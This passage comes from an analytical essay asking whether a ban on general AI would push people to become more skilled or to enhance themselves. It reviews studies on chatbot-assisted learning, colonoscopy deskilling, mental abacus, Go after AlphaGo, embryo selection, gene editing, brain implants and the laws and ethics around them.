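Under the agreement as drafted, only some of the tasks in the first row could put pressure on people. Plausible examples are managing a project for a year, choosing which research question to pursue and catching subtle errors in an AI's work. People do all of these today, some much better than others, so training might help. But if future general AI would have designed a drug in a week, no training would let a chemist do the same, and the fourth premise would fail.

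The list would also shrink over time as companies built better tools around old models. A 2026 model wouldn't have been trained on 2031 tax law, but its users could supply the text, and the agreement would permit a moderate amount of further training.

Countries that refuse to join the agreement might lose more than others. The agreement would deny them AI chips, and the proposal suggests that members could also cut off their remote access to AI. A company in such a country might have to rely on whatever chips and open models it already had, so it could face more pressure to improve its staff than a competitor in the United States.

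Barnett expects people to resist a ban more as they come to depend on AI, and would ideally keep existing systems running, partly to reduce that resistance. Campaigners for a ban therefore have a strong reason to leave in use the machines that would compete with better-trained people.

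## Whether people become more skilled when a machine is taken away

For tasks that would have no machine after a ban, the fifth premise depends partly on how much people can improve through training. An elder in *Dune* says that losing the machines forced human minds to develop. This could mean that people regained skills they had lost by relying on machines, or that they became better than anyone had been before the machines existed, as Herbert's human calculators did. Regained skill can't replace machines for work that people were never able to do.

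### Practising with a chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised problems and then took an exam on similar ones without notes or a laptop. Some classes practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used a tutoring version, which had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The rest used their textbooks and notes.

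| Help during practice | Practice grade (out of 100) | Exam grade (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutoring chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot got 48 per cent higher grades in practice, and the message they sent it most often was "What is the answer?" They then scored 17 per cent lower in the exam than pupils who had only had books, though they didn't think they had learned any less.

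In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, the same team considered whether the chatbot's mistakes had misled pupils, since it answered correctly only 51 per cent of the time. But its logical errors, by far the most common kind, had no significant effect on how pupils who used it did on the matching exam question. The researchers concluded that pupils had mainly used it as a "crutch", the same word Herbert's elder uses.

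The exam came at the end of the same session, so the experiment measured what pupils failed to learn in one practice period. It can't show whether they would have caught up later. Taking the chatbot away before the practice would presumably have raised their exam grade only to about 32, the level of pupils who practised with books.

Later research on adults and on a larger scale has had similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants worked on 12 fraction problems with AI and then lost access to it. They solved 57 per cent of the remaining problems, against 74 per cent for people who had never had AI, and they gave up on more of them. This gap may overstate the effect, because a screening test removed people who couldn't do basic fractions from the comparison group, while those with AI could use it to pass. A second experiment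 corrected for this, and the harm to later unassisted work appeared in all three of the study's experiments, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). That paper uses data from millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, and links generative AI to less study time and less knowledge gained.

These participants gave up sooner, the opposite of what Herbert predicted, but they had only just lost their AI, and he was writing about change over centuries.

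### Finding polyps without AI

Doctors who already have a skill are a better test of whether people lose it and regain it. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

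Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less attentive when they worked without AI. But Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see many more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if their early figures had been partly luck. Even when doctors used AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. That makes it more likely that something besides lost skill was lowering detection, although the fall without AI remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

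A Norwegian trial comes closer to a ban because the researchers took the AI away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
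|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's performance after the AI was removed differed significantly from its starting point. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error rules out an increase of more than about 12 per cent in the odds of finding a polyp. The result for the less experienced doctors is less certain, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The group had also had well over a year of extra practice by then, which could hide some loss of skill.

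Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors lost skill only while they were still using AI on other days. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline in performance in examinations without AI over three years, even though doctors at the hospital were using it in half the rooms. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of doctors losing skill through AI only in the Polish study. So the loss is plausible but not well established.

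If the Norwegian explanation is right, the doctors regained their skill by going back to ordinary work, without anyone designing a course for them or selecting better doctors. Such a recovery involves little of the design pressure that the fifth premise requires.

Even if doctors recover their skills, patients might still be worse off than they were with the machine. The review *Colorectal Cancer* cites a 2025 analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 20 per cent and cut missed adenomas by 55 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such trials may overstate the benefit if doctors in the groups without AI had already come to rely on it. But *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) also reports a benefit, based on a comparison of clinics with and without the device across more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals.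 Colonoscopy AI is narrow AI, so most proposed bans would leave it in use.

### Calculating on an imaginary abacus

Whether training can take people beyond the usual human level is a separate question. The nearest real counterparts to Herbert's human calculators are people who have learned mental abacus, a method of doing arithmetic by moving the beads of an imagined abacus.

Each column of a Japanese abacus stands for one digit. The bead above the bar counts as five, and each of the four below it counts as one. To add 7 to 8, a child starts with 8, which is the upper bead and three lower beads against the bar. Adding 7 is the same as adding 10 and taking away 3, so the child removes the three lower beads and adds one bead in the tens column. That leaves 15, and the child did not have to remember that 8 and 7 make 15.

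Pupils practise on a real abacus first and then on an imagined one. *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, a study of children in India, suggests that they store each column as a separate picture. Talking therefore disturbs them much less than it disturbs people who calculate in words. They seem able to hold only three or four columns at a time, but the best are very fast, and children as young as ten have won international calculation contests.

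Contest winners may have had unusual ability to begin with. *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (Barner, Alvarez and colleagues, 2016) reports a three-year trial of what ordinary children gain from abacus lessons, held at a charitable school for low-income families in Vadodara, India. The researchers randomly divided 204 children, aged five to seven, into two groups. One group had three hours of abacus lessons a week on top of normal mathematics, and the other had three extra hours of normal mathematics.

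At the end, the abacus group led in arithmetic by 0.6 standard deviations, so its average child did better than about 73 per cent of the other group. The lead was smaller on a standard calculation test (0.24) and on a timed test of simple sums (0.13). By chance, the abacus group had also been better at arithmetic before the lessons began. Barner and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each child's progress over time. They still found an advantage in arithmetic and on the standard calculation test, but they advise caution about its size.

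The gains did not spread to general mental ability. After three years the abacus children were no better at reasoning puzzles, rotating shapes in their heads or judging which of two groups of dots was larger. Their memory for words and positions improved faster in the first year, before they had started on the imaginary abacus, but the lead didn't last. The children who gained most in arithmetic already had a better memory for positions. The half with weaker memories did no better than they would have with ordinary lessons.

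A shorter course had less effect. *A one-year classroom-randomized trial of mental abacus instruction* (Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues, 2018) found no significant advantage in calculation or mental ability among American first- and second-graders.

Mental abacus shows that people can train themselves well beyond ordinary arithmetic, at least in one narrow skill. But it is poor evidence that banning a machine makes them do so, because children in India, China, Japan and Singapore learn it today, when every phone has a calculator.

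### Go players after AlphaGo

The best evidence against Herbert comes from professional players of the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other programs soon surpassed people too. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They rated each move by having a superhuman program estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice, with a smaller difference meaning a better move.

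Human play hardly improved for 66 years, then got much better after 2016 and 2017. Familiar moves gained about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of winning, and moves that took a game into a sequence nobody had played before gained about 1.1 points. These gains are small per move, but they add up because each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves.

Players could have improved by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked at situations where memory wouldn't help. Moves that differed from the program's choice, about 60 per cent of the total, had also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though by move 21 nearly every game has reached a position no one has seen before. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's line. Memorising probably helped, but it can't explain all of the improvement.

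The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so something else could have contributed to the improvement. Even so, the timing is hard to reconcile with Herbert's idea. Before 2016, Go professionals had no machine worth consulting. Their income depended on winning, which gave them a strong reason to improve, but by this measure they barely did until they had stronger programs to learn from.

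The defeat by AlphaGo also gave some Go players a new reason to work. Lee Sedol said afterwards, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more." But he retired in 2019, partly because he felt that AI could not be beaten, so a superior machine can discourage people too.

### Losing a teacher as well as a crutch

Chess players may not consult a program during a tournament game, but professionals learn from one at home, using it to prepare openings and find mistakes in their past games. Schools do something similar when they let pupils study with a chatbot and then hold exams without one. The Polish clinics switched their AI off on certain days, and Bastani and colleagues mention that American aviation regulators have advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they keep their skills. None of these measures needs a ban on the technology. This weakens the fifth premise, which requires that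 people improve more under a ban than they would without one.

A ban on all use of general AI would also stop people from learning from it. It would probably spare Go and chess programs, which are narrow AI, so the loss would be in subjects such as law, languages and programming, where people learn from general chatbots. MIRI's draft agreement would leave existing chatbots in place, so people could still use them to learn, or to do work without learning how to do it themselves.

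The value of such a teacher is still uncertain. The tutoring chatbot in Turkey more than doubled practice grades but did not raise exam grades. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people, in which those who got ChatGPT's hints improved by 17 per cent on mathematics problems, compared with about 2 per cent for those who got no help. *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations*, from gentic.news, describes a trial in which a tutor that chose problems to suit each pupil raised final test scores by 0.15 of a standard deviation. The ordinary chatbot in Turkey lowered exam grades by about 0.19 of a standard deviation. The schools and tests were different, so the comparison is rough, but banning a good tutor could lower pupils' scores about as much as banning a bad one would raise them.

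### How much work better training could cover

Even a moderate gain from training can matter a lot when a task is slightly too hard for many people. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve and that a task requires ability at least two standard deviations above the average, which 2.3 per cent of workers have. If training raised everyone by 0.6 of a standard deviation, the size of the abacus children's lead in arithmetic, 8.1 per cent could do the task, about three and a half times as many. This is the most favourable case for the claim. If the task required ability five standard deviations above the average, only about one person in 185,000 could do it even after the same training.

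Training helps less with work that ordinary people can do but machines did in bulk. In the earlier example where machines and labour had an elasticity of substitution of 2, an industry with 100 workers needed the labour of 400 to replace its machines. Suppose training made each worker 27 per cent more productive, the improvement the Polish doctors would make if their detection rate returned from 22.4 per cent to 28.4 per cent. The industry would then need 315 workers, so it would still have to hire more than two for each one it already had.

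None of these studies trained people for the work they would most likely have to do without a machine under a ban, such as running a project for a year. That work draws on many abilities at once, and the Indian children improved at little besides arithmetic after more than 100 hours of abacus lessons.

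## Selecting and altering people as a substitute for AI

Training works with the brains people already have. In *Dune*, people also altered their brains, and some would expect a real ban on general AI to lead to the same thing through embryo selection, gene editing or implants. A few of the best-known opponents of AI development would welcome that.

### Two arguments for smarter people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want governments to halt AI development and want much more research on raising human intelligence. They explain why in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want smarter people specifically to solve the alignment problem, which is how to build a superintelligence that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended. They think today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that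 merely sounds good, much as alchemists couldn't tell whether they knew how to make gold, but that people a step or two beyond Einstein might be able to. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure the plan would work, and they invite people who dislike it to support the halt anyway.

This proposal needs a research team, whereas the claim is about people doing the work AI would have done. The proposal also depends on governments or donors deciding to pay for enhancement, and Yudkowsky and Soares complain that hardly anyone does so now.

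Tsvi Benson-Tilsen comes closer to the claim in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He argues that people want general AI for cures, cheap energy, inventions and entertainment, and that "human intelligence can replace hypothetical AGI" as the source of them. People would have less reason to risk building a dangerous machine if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer. If he is right, enhancement would weaken the motive to break the ban and so support the second premise, that the ban holds.

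Benson-Tilsen accepts as valid the concern that some of the geniuses would build AI. He answers that good outcomes take more thought than bad ones, so extra intelligence should help the good side more, and that smarter researchers would see the danger sooner. The second answer is hard to reconcile with recent history. The people who built today's AI are far smarter than average, and several heads of AI companies kept developing it after signing a public warning in 2023 that it might cause human extinction.

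### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only one of the genetic methods that parents can buy. In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can then read DNA from a few cells of each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands or millions of genetic variants. The parents choose which embryo to transfer to the womb. Nobody alters any DNA, so the parents are choosing among children they could have had anyway.

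Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain in IQ points is

$$\text{gain}=E_n\times r\times\frac{15}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Eₙ is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve, where n is the number of embryos. For ten embryos it is 1.54. The predictor's accuracy, r, is the correlation between the score and IQ, and r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score accounts for. The standard deviation of IQ, 15, is divided by √2 because the genetic variance among siblings is half that of the general population.

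With ten embryos and a predictor that accounts for 10 per cent of the variation, r is 0.316 and the gain is 1.54 × 0.316 × 10.6, or about 5 points.

Companies now advertise better predictors than that. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, embryo-screening firms offered only disease risks until Nucleus Genomics began to predict IQ and other traits in mid-2025. A competitor, Herasight, followed within weeks with a predictor supposedly worth 6 to 9 points. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes the models Nucleus released in September 2026, which use about 7 million variants and account for about 19 per cent of the variation among siblings. Nucleus calculates a 14.3-point difference between the best and worst of ten embryos, but parents who pick the best one gain only half of that over an average embryo,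 about 7.2 points, which is close to the 7.1 the formula gives.

Herasight tested its score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings and found a correlation of 0.355 with results on a 13-question reasoning test. After correcting for the noise in such a short test, the company puts the correlation with ability at about 0.45. The geneticist Sasha Gusev is much more sceptical in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He used a large study of siblings to estimate that even a perfect score of this type could account for only 14 per cent of the variation in IQ. The scores available when he wrote accounted for 4.9 per cent.

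| Predictor | Share of variation in IQ | Gain from ten embryos, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Best available when Gusev wrote | 4.9 per cent | 3.6 points |
| Example above | 10 per cent | 5.2 |
| Herasight, uncorrected | 12.6 per cent | 5.8 |
| Gusev's ceiling | 14 per cent | 6.1 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 19 per cent | 7.1 |
| Herasight, corrected for noise in the test | 20 per cent | 7.3 |

The optimists and the sceptic disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Herasight's uncorrected figure is below Gusev's ceiling, and much of the remaining gap may come from whether one counts points on a test or points of underlying ability. Gusev simply thinks six points is not much, noting that a person's score typically changes by eight points if they retake an IQ test a month later.

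A more serious dispute is over how well the scores work within a family. A score can predict IQ partly by picking up which families are richer or better educated, but that doesn't help in choosing between siblings. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, a study from King's College London, notes that scores can predict up to 11 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability among unrelated people. A summary of the study reports that about half of the predictive power came from differences between families. If that means half of the 11 per cent, the gain from choosing among ten embryos falls from 5.4 IQ points to 3.8. Herasight found a much smaller loss, but it keeps part of its method secret, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

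All of these gains are predictions, since the children are too young to test or not yet born. In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims, including those about IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the watchdog found the company had overstated its accuracy, and that Nucleus will appeal. Even if the 19 per cent is right, and assuming that siblings' IQs correlate at 0.45, the higher-scoring of two embryos would grow up to have the higher IQ about 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

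Ten healthy embryos is also an optimistic number, and many transferred embryos do not lead to a birth. If each transfer had a 50% chance of success, parents would often end up with their second or third choice, and the average gain with Nucleus's predictor would fall from 7.1 points to about 5.2. Around 2016, Gwern's *Embryo selection* modelled the losses at each stage of IVF. With the much weaker predictors of the time, the estimated gain after these losses was 0.39 points in one group of patients and 0.68 in another.

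The effect on a whole country would be small. About 96,000 American babies were born through IVF in 2023. If selection had raised each baby's IQ by the full 7.1 points, some 3,900 more children born that year would have an IQ above 130, an increase of about 5 per cent on the roughly 82,000 expected without it. They would start work in the late 2040s.

### Editing, laboratory-grown eggs and implants

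Gene editing could in principle add variants that neither parent has. The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of DNA, and human embryos are bad at repairing such cuts. When Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tried it, embryos lost large pieces of chromosomes and sometimes whole chromosomes, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). Base editors are gentler because they change a single DNA letter without cutting both strands.

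In June 2026 Egli's team reported using base editors to change two sites in human embryos, one linked to cholesterol and one to the blood disorders sickle cell disease and β-thalassaemia. Palmgren (2026), in *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely*, reports that the edits were efficient and caused no detectable large deletions at those sites, but that some unintended changes occurred elsewhere. The team changed both sites at once in some embryos. But Zimmer (2026) explains in The New York Times that the base editor missed some cells, leaving embryos with a mixture of edited and unedited cells that might have made a child ill. One outside fertility specialist called the method "promising". Another researcher, Krishanu Saha, told Scientific American that it ["does not establish genome-wide safety or clinical readiness"](S18).

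Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* also gives Egli's reply that the first aim of the work is knowledge.

Editing for intelligence would be much harder than editing for one disease, because each genetic variant has such a small effect. Suppose a typical useful edit added 0.2 of an IQ point. Matching the 7 points from selection would take 35 edits, and if each had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding throughout the embryo, all 35 would succeed in about 2.5 per cent of embryos. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". He has a commercial interest in saying so, because Herasight sells embryo selection, but his view fits the Columbia results.

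Growing eggs and sperm from other cells, such as skin cells, would make selection more powerful by removing the limit on the number of embryos. With Nucleus's predictor, the formula gives 11.6 points for 100 embryos and 15 for 1,000. Scientists could also grow new eggs and sperm from the best embryos, combine them and select again, which would fit several generations into a few years. Japanese researchers produced healthy mice from laboratory-grown eggs in 2016, but as of November 2025 nobody had done the same in humans.

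Brain implants are the only one of these methods that could help adults, so they avoid the wait for a child to grow up. So far they have mainly restored lost abilities. In 2023 a Stanford team's implant let a paralysed woman produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The closest result to enhancement came in a 2018 study, where electrical stimulation improved word recall by about 15 per cent in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at reasoning.

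### Forty to fifty years

In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge tried to estimate when selecting and altering people could matter on a large scale. He imagines a system that combines laboratory-grown eggs and sperm, cheap DNA sequencing, much larger genetic studies, reliable editing and artificial wombs. At a guessed cost of $100,000 per child, the roughly $1 trillion that companies spend on AI data centres would pay for 10 million children a year, about as many as are born in China. Millidge mentions IQs of 300 or more, but warns that such figures come from extending a simple model far beyond the IQ of any living person.

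He allows 15 to 30 years before such a system could be in wide use, then at least 20 for the first children to grow up. That makes 35 to 50 years, but the children would need more time to achieve anything, so he settles on roughly 40 to 50.

This is a guess about technologies that mostly don't exist, and it could be wrong in either direction. Narrow AI for biology, which would probably stay legal under most proposed bans, might shorten the research, but medical practice could lengthen it. The British Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation, which replaces faulty DNA outside the cell nucleus, in 2015. Patients strongly supported it, but ten years later British doctors reported eight births. Children who were selected or altered would also still take as long to grow up. A ban with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have about a 40 per cent chance of surviving for 45 years,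 and the limits on computing in MIRI's draft might be hard to maintain for even five.

### Would enhanced people be safer than AI?

Millidge also thinks that enhanced people would be harder to align with everyone else's interests than AI would be. Humans are known to scheme, seek status and abuse power. Engineers can copy an AI, pause it, return it to an earlier version and, to some extent, read its reasoning, but they can do none of this with a person. Once they get one AI right, they can copy it, whereas every enhanced child would be different. Geneticists who wanted to select for kindness would have to find out which variants matter by studying people of ordinary ability, and each experiment would take 20 years. He also asks what society would do if one enhanced child in ten grew up to be a brilliant sociopath.

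Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people come "pre-aligned", because even the cleverest have much the same emotions and brain structure as everyone else. They still take the risk of a power grab seriously, so they would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and have them work in a carefully designed institution.

LessWrong user kh gives a fuller reply in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. kh argues that people who differ only slightly from us should have values that differ only slightly from ours, and that we have long experience of raising such people. Enhanced children would grow up in many families and countries, so no single laboratory would control them. They would need food, air and laws like everyone else, and would remain expensive to produce, so ordinary people could probably still find work. Change would also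 be slow enough for governments to respond. One commenter adds that a society could cope if one enhanced person in a hundred were a psychopath, because the other 99 could restrain them.

The two sides have different people in mind. Kh's argument is convincing for anything now on sale. Siblings differ by about 12 IQ points on average, so a child with 7 extra points is well within the range that families already know. Kh's argument is weaker for Millidge's population with IQs of 300, whose values nobody could predict from experience. But a ban on AI would have to last for decades before anyone had to deal with such people.

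### Laws against altering embryos

A government that banned general AI would often have already banned the most powerful way to change people, which is to modify the genes they inherit. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Seventy-five of these countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and none of the 96 explicitly allowed it. About 30 European countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty that forbids deliberate changes to the genes of future generations.

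China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited twin girls as embryos, and in 2021 it made implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. The United States restricts the practice less directly. Since December 2015, Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would involve edited embryos, and no trial can begin without the agency's permission.

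Selection faces fewer legal obstacles. No American federal law forbids parents to choose an embryo by predicted IQ, although in December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening. Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for listed serious conditions, but some British patients have used data-protection law to obtain their embryos' genetic data and sent it to American companies for ranking. As with AI chips, buyers can get around one country's rule if another country permits the product.

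Laws can change, and a government that had given up AI might be more willing to allow editing if it feared that a rival was already doing it. But the public mood that produced an AI ban could just as easily lead people to oppose editing, especially if Hoel's argument from human dignity had persuaded them. In May 2025 three organisations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. If that moratorium and an AI ban were both in force, the only legal genetic option in most places would be selection at best, which would add only a handful of IQ points.

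### Coercion and inequality

Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, condemns a company that lets parents choose the embryo they find most genetically acceptable. Defenders of embryo selection usually answer that historical eugenics was compulsory, whereas these parents choose freely. That difference matters, since American states sterilised more than 60,000 people against their will in the twentieth century. But parents can face pressure without any law. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that screening companies push parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Selection would not increase the number of places at a university, but if most applicants had been selected for intelligence, a couple who preferred not to select would put their own child at a disadvantage.

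The cost adds to existing inequality. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) points out that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. The advantage also depends on ancestry. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* notes that researchers developed the scores almost entirely from people of Western European descent. Herasight's score kept only about two-thirds of its effect among African Americans, which would reduce a gain of 7.3 points to less than 5. A commenter on kh's essay expects a broad range of ability instead of two separate castes, since parents will want different things and genes only partly determine the result. That is plausible for the first generation or two, especially if the price falls.

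Singapore's government tried to select people because it thought talent was scarce. In 1983 its prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, worried publicly that educated women were having too few children for a country with no resources except its people. The next year the government gave graduate mothers of three or more children priority in school admissions, and offered cash to poor, less educated women who agreed to sterilisation after one or two children. Many Singaporeans were outraged, including some of the graduates. Partly because of this anger, the ruling party's share of the vote fell by about 13 percentage points in December 1984, and the government withdrew the school scheme in 1985. A belief that talent is scarce can therefore create political pressure for selection, and voters can stop it within two years.

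### Pressure with and without a ban

Investors are already putting money into enhancement, although no country has banned general AI. Founders Fund, the venture capital firm linked to Peter Thiel, has backed the embryo-testing start-up Nucleus. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (December 2026) reports that Nucleus screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and offers predictions of intelligence. Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that the New York start-up Origin Genomics is trying to prove that editing disease genes in embryos can be safe enough to justify. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, raised $650 million in 2025.

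This growth shows that enhancement can expand without a ban on general AI. It doesn't show that a ban would add nothing, because cheaper sequencing and larger genetic databases would have helped these companies either way. Testing the fifth premise requires comparing enhancement with and without a ban, and the answer seems to differ between implants and embryos.

Some backers of brain implants promote them partly as a way to keep up with AI. Musk has said since Neuralink's early years that even harmless AI would leave people behind unless they could connect to it directly. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that merging people with machines was probably the best available outcome. He later co-founded an implant company, Merge Labs, and OpenAI invested in it in January 2026. If a ban stopped AI from advancing, investors who believed this argument would have less reason to fund implants,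 but paralysed patients would need them just as much.

In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhanced people could not keep up with a superintelligence. They compare the attempt to building a cyborg horse that could race a Model T, which may be possible in principle but could not have been done with the technology of 1908. They argue that screens already deliver information to the brain about as fast as it can absorb it, and that a device that delivered skills or understanding would have to use the brain's own way of storing them, which scientists are far from decoding. An AI with the same abilities as an enhanced person could also run thousands of times faster.

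If they are right, an AI boom creates demand for implants that can't do what buyers hope. A ban would reduce that demand but make any real improvement more valuable, because machines would stop increasing their lead over people. Yudkowsky and Soares want the halt first for a similar reason. Enhanced researchers would need decades, which they wouldn't have during an arms race.

General AI might reduce what employers pay for intelligence, so a ban could make embryo selection worth more to parents by preventing that. Suppose each IQ point adds 1 per cent to earnings of $60,000 a year over a 40-year career that starts at 25. A gain of seven points is worth $4,200 a year, or about $21,000 at birth when discounted at 5 per cent a year. If general AI would have halved the premium, a ban that lasted for the child's whole career would add about $10,600 to the value of selection. But if the ban had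 a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 28 per cent chance of lasting until the child started work, and the expected addition would be less than $3,000. An American IVF cycle often costs $15,000 or more. The extra money might persuade some couples already having IVF to pay to have their embryos scored, but it would be unlikely to persuade others to start IVF.

The result of Gwern's older analysis also depends on the value assigned to intelligence. For couples already having IVF, selection lost $358 on average under the lowest estimate of what an IQ point is worth and gained $6,230 under the highest, in 2016 dollars. Parents also have motives other than higher wages, and most of those, such as avoiding disease, would be the same with or without AI.

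A ban could have a larger effect through the money it freed. One per cent of the $1 trillion in data-centre spending would be $10 billion a year, many times what embryo-screening and implant companies raise now. These companies might get little of it, since investors could put it into permitted machines that pay off sooner. A ban would also put some of their current funding at risk, because it comes from people who made their fortunes in technology. Altman, for instance, has invested in Preventive, a start-up that studies embryo editing, and a ban on general AI would make OpenAI much less valuable.
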